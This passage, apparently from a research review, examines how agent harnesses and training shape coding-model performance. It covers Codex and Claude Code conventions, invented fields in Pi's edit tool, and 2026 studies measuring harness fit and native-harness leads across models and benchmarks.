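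OpenAI now addresses part of this problem with explicit labels. GPT-5.3-Codex can send progress reports while it works, and each message has a "phase" field that marks it as commentary or as the final answer. OpenAI warns that performance can fall significantly if an outside harness drops these labels when it sends the history back. The company also advises against prompts that ask for a plan up front, since these can make a run stop early.

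### What stays in the context

Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten the history, and training gives the model practice with one way of doing it. Willison quotes OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to keep working across several context windows by compaction. When a session nears the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and the model continues from that. Training rewards or penalises the responses after a compaction like any others, so it favours responses that work well from the kind of record Codex produces. It is unclear how much this adds. As Willison pointed out at the time, Claude Code already summarised long sessions automatically.

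Training can also tie a model to a harness's smaller conventions. OpenAI recommends limiting each tool result to about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments), split evenly between the beginning and the end, with a note in the middle about what is missing. When a model makes several calls at once, OpenAI recommends putting all the calls before all the results. It recommends both because they are closer to what the model saw in training. Codex also inserts a project's instruction files into the conversation under a fixed heading, and OpenAI trained the model to follow them closely.

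A harness with different conventions can hide information the model has learned to rely on. For example, test programs usually print their summary of failures last, so a model that habitually runs the whole test suite and reads the end of the output would do badly in a harness that keeps only the beginning. OpenAI gives no figures for how much any of these choices matters.

### The invented fields in Pi's edit tool

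The most detailed public account of a model that seems tied to a harness comes from Ronacher, who reported in July 2026 that two new Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when calling Pi's edit tool. Each item in the tool's list of edits should contain only the old text and the new text. In the failing calls, the model wrote both correctly, down to the last byte in the cases he inspected, but added a field such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `in_file` or an empty `oldText2`. He counted more than a dozen such names. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. Older Claude models didn't have this problem, so it began with the better models.

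The failure was also hard to reproduce, because a fresh request to edit a file worked every time. To reproduce it, Ronacher needed a transcript from another Pi user, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. When he continued that session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate.

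Turning on strict mode stopped all the failures in his runs. Normally a model writes a tool call as free text, and the harness checks afterwards that it fits the schema. In strict mode, the server rules out any token that would break the schema as the model writes, so if only two field names are allowed, the model cannot produce a third.

Ronacher offers his explanation as a hypothesis. He supposes that Anthropic's recent post-training includes Claude Code or a harness very like it. There, an edit is a flat record with one optional extra field, `replace_all`. A model with a lot of practice on that format might have learned that an edit can end with one more option. Pi's tool has no such option, so the model makes up a plausible name, and a different one each time. Because Claude Code discards unknown fields without raising an error, training would have done little to discourage this. That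 last step is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which training neither encourages nor discourages an extra field that the harness tolerates.

Another possible explanation, which Ronacher raises himself, is that Pi's format is difficult. Anthropic's models seem to write simple text parameters directly, but they have to write a list of edits as JSON, a strict data format, with special codes for every quotation mark and line break. After several hundred tokens of this, the model has to either close the record or add a comma and another field. The invented fields appear at this point, where a mistake is most likely whatever harness the model trained in. This explains where the errors occur, but not why older models avoided them with the same tool, unless something else about the newer ones changed, such as how they write long strings.

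Pi had changed as well. According to pi-mono's *Changelog*, the release notes for Pi's code, the list of edits became the tool's only input form on 29 March 2026. Every edit then had to use this more difficult format, which could explain a growing number of complaints but not a difference between models using the same version of the tool. However, Ronacher's evidence for that difference is limited, because he reports no failure rates for the older models and his 20% comes from continuing a single session.

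The invented fields could also come from a general weakness in the new models' tool calls, or from a change in how Anthropic's servers process them. If Opus 4.8 also invents fields inside Claude Code, the silent repairs would hide them from users, and Pi would only be where the fault became visible. The success of strict mode doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it blocks a forbidden field whatever the cause. The Codex models Ronacher tested had no such problem, but this is weak evidence because they come from another developer and use a different format for tool calls.

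People without access to the training could still test the two leading explanations. They could give the old and new models four edit tools that combine a flat or nested format with Claude Code's field names or unfamiliar ones. If the format is at fault, failures should occur mainly with the nested tools. If Claude Code's schema is at fault, the flat tool with unfamiliar names should also cause failures, at least in the newer models. Either way, the effect on a benchmark score would depend on the rest of the harness. Pi lets the model try again, so a malformed call wastes a little time and money. A workflow that rejects malformed output and has no retry would fail the task.

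### Editing habits by model family

Pi's case involves one tool and one family of models. For *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services ran 38 models from seven families through one open-source harness on four coding benchmarks, collecting about 154,000 runs. They found that GPT models prefer to edit with apply_patch and that performance depends on respecting such preferences. Grok 4.20 did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools that together did the same work. Line numbers in file views helped most models, but Grok had trouble telling them apart from the surrounding text, so the researchers turned them off for it.

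The models also differed in which instructions worked best. To stop Claude models from reasoning too long without checking anything, the researchers gave them a numerical target, such as making more than 50 tool calls. Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often made empty tool calls until they reached the number. Telling those models to use tools as much as possible worked better.

Gupta and colleagues call these preferences "a by-product of training", which fits what OpenAI discloses about apply_patch. For Grok, this explanation is an interpretation, because the researchers only tested finished models from the outside. To accommodate the preferences, they kept the loop and the feedback the same for every model and added small adapters for each model family. With these adapters, the published score was inside or below the harness's 95% confidence interval for 61 of 66 model-benchmark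 pairs. This suggests that much of the fit between a model and its harness comes from a small set of formats and prompts that outsiders can imitate. The result doesn't show how the models would score without the adapters.

### Harnesses change to suit models

In the weight-update formula, the harness stays fixed and the model changes, but a company that makes both can also adapt the harness to the model. In the passage that Willison quotes, Chua adds that OpenAI shapes the harness around how the model plans, calls tools and recovers from failure. A native harness and its model can therefore fit each other partly because of training and partly because engineers have adjusted the harness to the finished model.

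The Claude Code team, for example, now writes a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each session) for each model, Thariq Shihipar and Cat Wu said in the July 2026 interview with Willison. It cut the prompt by 80% for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 but kept the full text for older models. Using a large set of tests, the team found that models from around the time of Opus 4 did better with many examples, while newer ones did better without them. It also found that long lists of prohibitions could confuse the newer models when they conflicted with a user's instructions. OpenAI similarly uses a prompt for GPT-5-Codex that is about 40% as long as the one for GPT-5.

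Edit tools change in the same way. Claude Code accepts `old_str`, probably to accommodate models that had trained on the published text editor, as Ronacher presumes. Codex's terminal tool has changed too. OpenAI's 2025 prompt for GPT-5-Codex had the model write commands as a list of separate parts, but its guide for GPT-5.3-Codex recommends a single string because OpenAI had seen better performance with it.

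This mutual adjustment, or co-adaptation, complicates fixed-model comparisons in two ways. First, the name of a harness no longer identifies a single arrangement. If a researcher runs Opus 4.8 and an older Claude model in Claude Code, the two get different instructions, so part of any difference between them may come from the prompt. In the Y(a, t) notation, arm a itself changes with the checkpoint. Second, the autonomous arm can have an advantage apart from training. If that arm is Codex or Claude Code, a team has tuned it to the checkpoint with a large set of tests. A bounded workflow that the researcher wrote for the experiment has had neither the training nor the tuning, and the researcher can't tell from the final scores which of the two mattered more.

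Breunig (2026), in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, expects co-adaptation to make frontier models more like appliances that work best with the software they came with. Independent harnesses would lose much of their value, and customers would gain reliability but be locked in. He sees fine-tuning by customers as the way out, but notes that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Ronacher likewise thinks that fighting a model's trained habits is probably futile if the aim is the best performance. In a comment on the Pi case, Willison (2026) asks whether independent harnesses should instead carry several edit tools and use whichever suits the current model. Gupta and colleagues' adapters are a version of this approach, and their results suggest it can work well. Model developers could also loosen the tie by training one model across several harnesses.

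## What happens when researchers change the harness a model is trained in?

Outsiders can't retrain a Claude or GPT model in another harness, so experiments that vary the training harness use open-weight models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion weights. Training in a harness raised a model's score in that harness by less than a point in one experiment and by more than 20 points in another. Researchers didn't train one checkpoint for a loop and another for a fixed workflow in any of these experiments, so the results measure harness fit in general and apply to autonomy only by analogy.

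### Adding information after training

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, built three harnesses for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. All three use the same loop and the same 13 tools, such as Go, Take and Clean, and the model makes one call at a time for at most 50 steps. The harnesses differ in how much information they give the model. The low harness describes each tool in one line and returns little more than the plain result of each action. The middle harness also lists, after every step, the tools that would work next. The high harness adds longer tool descriptions, which explain, for example, that the model must be at a drawer before it can open it, and reminds the model what it is carrying. The list of working tools comes from the simulator, so many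 real harnesses could not supply it.

The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately in each harness, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GiGPO. GRPO compares whole attempts at a task. GiGPO also compares single steps that start from the same situation, so it can reward a good step inside a failed attempt. Each training run made 500 updates, and each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 64,000 attempts per run.

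They then took the checkpoints trained in the low harness and ran them in the richer ones. The table gives the percentage of 274 test tasks that each checkpoint solved.

| Model and algorithm | Trained and run in low | Trained in low, run in high | Trained and run in high | Shortfall from late addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 10.1 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 | 67.6 | 82.1 | 14.5 |
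| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 | 55.4 | 77.9 | 22.5 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 4.7 |

With the middle harness in place of the high one, the shortfalls were 4.2, 13.9, 20.7 and 3.4 points.

Training can hide the value of a harness's extra information, as it did for the 7B model trained with GRPO. Before this training, moving the model from the low harness to the high one raised its score from 7.4% to 29.0%. After training in the low harness, the same move lowered its score by 0.2 points. A fixed-model comparison using that checkpoint would therefore show no benefit from the extra information, although the benefit is 22.3 points with matched training.

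Almost half of the 22.5-point shortfall comes from one kind of chore, examining an object under a lamp. The 7B model solved 18.3% of these tasks in the low harness before training. After GRPO training there, it solved none, even when tested in the high harness. The checkpoint trained in the high harness solved 86.0%. These chores are 31 of the 274 test tasks, so they account for about 10 points of the shortfall. The low-harness checkpoint seems to have lost the ability to do this type of task during training, which might not happen in another run. The scores are averaged over three random seeds, but the paper mentions the seeds when describing its evaluation and doesn't make clear whether they include repeated training runs. When the same model was trained with GiGPO, it had no comparable loss and the shortfall was under 5 points.

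The researchers also did not run the high-trained checkpoints in the low harness, so the table lacks one of the four scores that a full comparison needs. Training in the high harness may simply teach household tasks better, in which case its checkpoints would do well in the low harness too. The 22.3 points therefore combine the value of the information, the value of training with it, and harness fit.

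*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) tests the effect of removing parts of the training harness, using software repair tasks. The researchers trained a 9-billion-weight model while a second model repeatedly adjusted the harness's tools and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. Removing the adjusted tools and hooks at deployment lowered performance by up to 7.7 points. A third model also wrote advice for particular tasks during training, and the gains from this advice remained after it was removed. In this case, the trained model depended far more on the tools and hooks than on the written advice.

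Kim and colleagues also tested whether a little extra training repairs a mismatch between harnesses. They took the 3B checkpoints trained in the low harness for 500 updates and gave them another 100 in the middle or high harness. With GiGPO, the score in the high harness rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for the checkpoint trained there from the start. In the middle harness it rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2%. With GRPO, the results were similar: the score rose from 59.6% to 63.3% in the high harness (against 69.7%) and from 57.5% to 58.2% in the middle one (against 61.7%). The extra training therefore closed between about a sixth and somewhat more than half of the gap, even though the adapted checkpoints had 600 updates in total and the others had 500. The researchers did not try a longer adaptation, so it is unknown whether more training would close the rest.

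### Renaming and regrouping the tools

The same researchers also changed the tool schema after training while keeping each harness's information the same. In the original schema, the model moves to a drawer with `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. A renamed schema gives every tool a new name, so this call becomes `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A regrouped schema merges the 13 tools into five, so the call becomes `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The instructions always described the current schema, so the model had the information it needed to write correct calls.

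Training with GRPO in the low harness made the 7B model much better at household chores with the original tools, where it scored 55.6% after training. It scored almost as well with the renamed tools, at 54.3%, but its score with the regrouped tools fell from 13.5% before training to 2.7% after.

That was the worst result among the 12 trained checkpoints (two models, two algorithms, three harnesses). The 3B model trained with GRPO in the low harness scored about the same on the regrouped tools as its untrained version, 5.2% against 5.4%. The other ten scored at least 11 points above the untrained model in the same harness. Renaming alone usually did little harm, but it lowered that 3B checkpoint's score by 36 points.

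Kim and colleagues sorted the tool calls of the 7B model trained with GiGPO to see what went wrong. With the regrouped schema, 81.2% of the low-trained checkpoint's calls were malformed, as were 75.1% of the middle-trained one's. Typical errors were `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`, which belong to neither the old schema nor the new one. They resemble the plausible but invented fields that Ronacher found in Pi's edit tool, except that here the researchers know which schema the model trained on. The high-trained checkpoint wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid form. Its score still fell from 86.9% to 69.6%, because more than a third of its valid calls were for actions that were impossible at that moment.

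Kim and colleagues conclude that a model trained in a richer harness performs better when its tools change. A model may learn to read descriptions by training with longer ones, though the results are not entirely consistent. With GRPO, for example, the 7B checkpoint trained in the middle harness scored 63.6% on the regrouped tools, compared with 53.0% for the one trained in the high harness.

The researchers repeated the schema test in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with the 3B model. The training schema had one tool for searching and one for clicking, and the new schema split the click tool into five, such as one for choosing a product option. The richer harness kept a list of the options already chosen, while the poorer one left the model to keep track of them. With GiGPO, the success rate of the checkpoint from the poorer harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5% under the new schema, and its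 runs lengthened from 5.0 to 10.6 turns. The checkpoint from the richer harness fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. This supports the schema result in a second environment, but the researchers did not repeat the test of adding information late, so the 22.5-point figure comes from ALFWorld alone.

### Four coding harnesses and four trained checkpoints

ALFWorld's harnesses are small variations on one design. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, instead trained models in finished coding products. Their software places a relay between the model and the unmodified harness. The relay records every prompt the harness sends and every token the model writes, which is enough for reinforcement learning. They used it to train a Qwen model inside Codex and Claude Code.

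The starting checkpoint was Qwen3.5-4B. The paper calls it the base model, although it describes the checkpoint as already well suited to Qwen Code, the coding harness made by Qwen's developer. Training in each harness used GRPO and made one pass through 293 repair tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 4,700 attempts. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench.

| Harness | Starting checkpoint | After training in that harness | Gain |
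|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The paper's abstract states that the method improves Qwen3.5-4B in four harnesses. Each row is a separate training run from the same starting checkpoint, and the researchers tested each trained checkpoint only in its own harness, so the results don't show a single trained model improving in all four. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment the same way in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. The scores before training therefore compare harnesses with the model held fixed, while the scores after training compare them under matched training.

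The gap between Qwen Code and Codex can be calculated both ways:

Before training: 34.6 − 3.8 = 30.8 points

After training: 35.2 − 26.4 = 8.8 points

The gap shrank by 22.0 points, or 71%, because one gain was 22.6 points and the other was 0.6. A researcher who ran only the starting checkpoint would have credited Qwen Code's design with an advantage 3.5 times as large as the one that remained after a modest amount of training for each. The spread between the best and worst of the four harnesses fell from 30.8 to 14.0 points, and the best harness changed from Qwen Code to Pi.

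The paper gives no error ranges. With 500 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 3 points. The gains in Claude Code and Qwen Code may therefore be noise (Qwen Code's 0.6 points is three tasks), and Pi's lead is also uncertain. The 22-point reduction in the gap is several times larger than its standard error of about 4 points, but there was only one training run per harness, and results can also vary between runs.

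Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to the model's initial unfamiliarity with it, since Codex has its own action format, context management and method of submitting patches. This is a reasonable reading, because the same weights could already solve a third of the tasks in other harnesses, and the same amount of training in Qwen Code added almost nothing. But the researchers did not test the Codex-trained checkpoint in Qwen Code. If its score had risen there too, some of the 22.6-point gain would be general skill. As for the remaining 8.8 points, Codex may suit a 4-billion-weight model less well than Qwen Code does, or the training may have been too short to close the gap. The pass rate during training in Codex rose from 9.5% over the first ten steps to 54.5% over the last ten, with no sign in the paper that it had levelled off.

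*Orchard* (2026), a paper on an open-source system for training agents, reports scores for models tested in both their own and each other's training harnesses, though for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned one checkpoint on transcripts from mini-SWE-agent and another on transcripts from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and ran both in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the two matched pairs solved 53.5% and 57.9%, and the two mismatched pairs solved 19.0% and 28.0%. Harness fit, the average advantage of the matched pairs, is about 32 points (55.7 − 23.5). Each checkpoint did at least 25 points better in its own harness, so comparing the harnesses with one checkpoint held fixed would strongly favor whichever harness that checkpoint was trained in. With matched training, the harnesses differ by only 4.4 points. Both are autonomous loops, so differences in autonomy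 don't explain these results. The fit may be so strong because supervised fine-tuning directly copies the form of the transcripts.

### One model trained across four harnesses

Developers might try to avoid the problem by training a single checkpoint in several harnesses. Le and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned it on successful transcripts from four harnesses: OpenHands, Qwen Code, SWE-agent and Aider, where the model works through plain chat without tool calls. They then applied reinforcement learning to 5,543 stored attempts at 183 tasks, collected in the same four harnesses.

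The experiment mainly tested which attempts the algorithm should compare. Suppose all attempts at a task pass in OpenHands and fail in Aider. If the algorithm compares each attempt only with others in the same harness, every reward equals the average for its harness, so R − b is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it pools the harnesses, it reinforces the OpenHands attempts and discourages the Aider ones. The researchers trained one checkpoint with each rule, on identical data. Comparing within harnesses gave 55.1% of the stored attempts a weight of zero, while pooling gave every attempt a nonzero weight.

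On SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts per task in each of the four harnesses, both checkpoints scored only slightly higher than the fine-tuned one. The average gain was 0.48 points with the within-harness rule and 0.77 points with pooling. The 95% interval for the pooling gain is 0.03 to 1.52 points, but it includes zero after correction for five comparisons.

The researchers also ran the checkpoints in a minimal loop that none of the checkpoints had trained in. With eight attempts per task, the gains there were −0.03 and +0.13 points, and both intervals include zero. The gains may still have transferred, because the researchers estimate that the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more. It would probably have missed a full transfer of a 0.77-point gain.

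The choice of harness affected the solve rate far more than training did. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate was 9.27% in OpenHands and 2.14% in Aider. That 7.13-point spread is more than nine times the larger training gain, though the spread compares the best and worst harnesses while the gain is averaged over all four. Training did not narrow the spread, which was 5.5 points for the original Qwen3-8B and 7.6 points for the checkpoint trained with pooling. In Polar's experiment, Codex caught up because its checkpoint was trained only in Codex. Le and colleagues trained their checkpoints in all four harnesses at once, and on the selected tasks the stronger harnesses supplied more of the successes to learn from.

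Training also barely changed how the model worked. The researchers sorted its actions into types such as searching, editing and testing, then compared the mixes using a standard measure of distance between distributions. The mix differed at least 59 times as much between any two harnesses as between the fine-tuned checkpoint and the pooled one in the same harness.

How a second model, Seed-Coder-8B, compared with Qwen3-8B depended on the harness. In the minimal loop, Seed-Coder-8B solved 5.0% of tasks and Qwen3-8B solved 4.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In SWE-agent, Seed-Coder-8B solved 0.6% and Qwen3-8B solved 4.0%. In OpenHands and Qwen Code, all 1,000 of Seed-Coder-8B's runs ended in a harness error without a patch. The models differ in the length of context they accept as well as in their training formats, so these results don't show whether a mismatch between training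 format and harness was the cause.

Le and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of training in several harnesses because none of their checkpoints trained in just one. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a paper on training agents inside existing harnesses, includes that comparison. Its researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which has about 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time, on assistant tasks. One version trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness. The other trained in ZeroClaw, Codex, and OpenClaw, the larger system that ZeroClaw simplifies. The rest of the training recipe was the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on ClawEval, a benchmark of everyday assistant work.

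| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training only in ZeroClaw raised the model's scores slightly in the other harnesses, by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three harnesses raised them by 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex. So a fixed-model comparison of ZeroClaw with Codex gives a gap of 20.3 points for the untrained model, 29.2 for the model trained only in ZeroClaw, and 16.0 for the model trained in all three. The model trained in all three also scored slightly higher in ZeroClaw than the model trained only there. The paper gives no error ranges for these scores.

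### Why the estimates differ

The three main studies used similar algorithms, but their conditions were far apart.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Range of starting scores | Attempts used in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | 1.3–29.0% on household chores | 64,000 per run, made during training in one harness |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4B | 3.8–34.6% on code repair | About 4,700 per run, made during training in one harness |
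| Le and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B, after fine-tuning | 2.0–8.5% on code repair | 5,543, made before training in four harnesses |

Model size alone cannot explain the results, because the 4-billion-weight model gained 22.6 points in Codex while the 8-billion-weight model gained less than one point on average.

A low starting score matters more, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. Le and colleagues could use only 183 of their 1,008 tasks, since the others had no mix of successes and failures. Kim and colleagues had the same problem when they trained the 3B model only on the hardest chores. It could solve none of them at the start, and training had no effect in any harness. Training only on medium chores had no effect in the low harness, but with GRPO in the high harness it raised the overall score to 69.7%. In their abstract for the ICML machine-learning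 conference, Kim and colleagues write that the smaller model needs a harness for training to have any effect. That holds for the medium chores but is too strong for the full set of tasks, on which the 3B model went from 1.3% to 56.0% in the low harness.

Low scores can have different causes, however. Qwen3.5-4B scored 3.8% in Codex but 34.6% in Qwen Code, so it struggled in Codex largely because of the form that harness required, and a few thousand attempts were enough to fix much of the problem. Qwen3-8B scored below 9% in every harness that Le and colleagues tried. Its main problem was probably that it could barely repair code, which a short training run is unlikely to fix. Low scores also make large relative differences look small in percentage points. Qwen3-8B solved more than four times as many tasks in OpenHands as in Aider, but the difference was only 7.13 points, compared with the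 30.8 points between Qwen3.5-4B's scores in Codex and Qwen Code.

A model's initial familiarity with a harness affects how much it has left to learn. The model in Polar gained least in Qwen Code, its own developer's harness, and most in the harness where it had scored worst. But it also gained 6.2 points in Pi, where its starting score matched the one in Qwen Code, so the gains don't follow a simple rule. Le and colleagues measured gains from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on transcripts from all four harnesses. That fine-tuning could have hidden some harness fit, but it hid little because it had raised the average score by only about 0.15 points.

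The amount of training per harness also differed. Xu and colleagues gave each checkpoint about 4,700 attempts in one harness, made by the model as it learned. Le and colleagues divided a similar number among four harnesses and replayed attempts that the model had made beforehand. When they replaced the stored attempts with new ones halfway through, the score in the unseen harness barely changed (+0.13 points, with an interval of about one point either way). Using old attempts therefore probably doesn't explain the small gains on its own, although they refreshed the data only once. The choice of algorithm can matter just as much. The 7B model's shortfall was 22.5 points with GRPO and 4.7 with GiGPO.

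### How far small-model results reach

Kim and colleagues limit their claims to small and medium-sized open models trained for narrow, repetitive work with tools. Le and colleagues note that their results come from a model with low solve rates and may not apply to stronger agents.

Frontier models could depend on their training harness either less or more than these small models do. Their developers train them on far more tasks and formats, which should help them follow an unfamiliar schema from its description, something the 7B model in ALFWorld often failed to do. But developers may also train them in their own harness for far more than the few thousand attempts that changed Qwen3.5-4B's score in Codex by 22.6 points.

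Kim and colleagues' one test of a commercial model supports the view that stronger models adapt more easily. With no further training, GPT-5 Mini solved 28.1% of the chores in the low harness and 68.3% in the high one. This gain of 40.2 points was almost twice that of the untrained 7B model, so the larger model made better use of information that arrived only at test time. The test was a single run. The high harness also adds plain-language hints without changing the form of the tool calls, so the test doesn't show what GPT-5 Mini would do with tools that conflict with the ones it trained on.

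## Do frontier models do best in their developers' own harnesses?

If training inside a harness makes a model better at using it, Claude models should score highest in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex. Outsiders can't retrain these models, but they can run them in different harnesses, and several groups did so in 2026. In most of their tests, models scored within a few points of each other in the developer's own harness and a good alternative. The developer's harness scored clearly higher in some tests and lower in others.

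Each test measures a native lead, which is the model's score in its native harness minus its score in another one. The lead has two parts:

lead = q + f

Here q is how much better the native harness is for models in general, and f is the extra gain this model gets from fitting that harness. A lead of zero could mean that there is no fit, or that 5 points of fit offset a harness that is 5 points worse for models in general. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to run other developers' models in the native harness as well, which few of the groups did.

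### Sixty-six pairings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran the widest comparison. They tested five models in each of four harnesses that accept any model: OpenHands, Pi, openJiuwen (a framework for building agents) and DeepSeek Harness (from the Chinese developer DeepSeek). They also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Across three benchmarks, this came to 66 configurations. TUA-Bench has 120 general command-line tasks, ALE-CLI has 99 tasks from professional work, and the third set has 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the first two benchmarks give partial credit.

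| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 in its best other harness | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in its best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 (openJiuwen) | 63.7 | 66.4 (openJiuwen) |
| ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 (OpenHands) | 56.3 | 58.5 (Pi) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 55.6 | 60.3 (Pi) |

Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, while GPT never scored highest in Codex. Beating all four alternatives is a hard standard for a native harness, though, because the best alternative's score is partly luck. Against the average of the four, Claude Code led by 7.0, 4.8 and 8.3 points, while Codex trailed by 0.6 points on TUA-Bench and led by 1.8 and 1.6 on the others. Choosing one of the four at random instead of the native harness would therefore have lowered Claude's score by several points on average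 and barely changed GPT's.

Li and colleagues counted one run per task, and the Terminal-Bench 4 gaps in the table are only a few tasks. OpenHands solved 36 tasks to Claude Code's 31, and Pi solved 38 to Codex's 35. Differences of that size could easily come from chance.

The differences between third-party harnesses were much larger. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% of the tasks in OpenHands and 30.2% in Pi, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in Pi. Claude's score was therefore about 8 points higher than GPT's in OpenHands and about 30 points lower in Pi.

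To find out why, Li and colleagues compared transcripts of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. The models started nearly all repairs themselves (180 of 192 responses to a failure), so the outcome often depended on whether the harness reported the failure to the model. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and a command that hangs returns nothing. In one task, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP and left it waiting for input. In Pi, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a time-out, and Kimi then worked out the cause and completed the task. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on 56–67% of its shell commands in Pi, which may be why the lack of a default hurts it less.

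Kimi also repeatedly sent edit calls to one OpenHands tool without the required content. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and 48 of Kimi's runs ended this way. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Errors like these resemble the malformed calls of the models that Kim and colleagues trained, but Li and colleagues did not have access to Kimi's training and could not trace the errors to it.

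### Average leads close to zero

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared each company's own harness with deepagents, which works with any provider's models. He used private tasks to ensure that the models had not been trained on them. The tasks came from four unpublished codebases belonging to his organisation and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in each harness.

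| Model | Native harness | deepagents | Native lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Both intervals include leads and losses of several points. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi included every task on which the two native systems had disagreed in an earlier screening. Those tasks made up 30% of the final pool but only 9% of the full set.

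The result for Opus also depends on a scoring rule. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. Opus ran out of time once in Anthropic's software and in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents, where 11 of the 32 had already produced a correct patch. If those 11 runs counted as failures, as his preregistered plan specified, Opus would score about 5.6 points higher in Anthropic's software than in deepagents, instead of 1.25 points lower. A user who wants an agent that finishes its work by itself might reasonably prefer the stricter scoring.

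Repeated runs of one unchanged setup also give different scores, and most comparisons do not measure by how much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did. At Shandong University, they ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and then reran many of the same setups with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the result of 13% of the tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. A change of harness also altered 13%, and a change of model altered 26%. (These are medians over many pairs of runs.)

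A harness might still have reliably won its own set of tasks. Liu and Han tested this with two Qwen models, using tasks that exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved in each of two runs. The winner was the same in both runs for five of these tasks and changed for seven, which is about what chance would give.

On the larger pool of 447 easier tasks, the study tested whether harnesses were equivalent, which is stricter than failing to find a difference. Two harnesses count as equivalent within 5 points only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent met this standard with all four models tested on the pool, and their average difference across those models was 0.2 points. OpenCode met it with two of the models but not with the two Qwen models.

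The pool included one true native pairing, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. It solved 95.1% of the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed, against 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. The intervals put the lead between 0 and 4 points, and neither lead is statistically significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a harness to help, but a 2-point lead still means that failures fall from about 7% to 5%. Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks, where Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

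Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in three other versions of Claude Code: one without file-editing tools, one without the shell, and one released a year earlier. In each, it stayed within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks. Anthropic describes its published editing tool as built into the model, yet Claude managed without Claude Code's version of it. With only 45 tasks, though, the test would miss a 13-point loss about half of the time.

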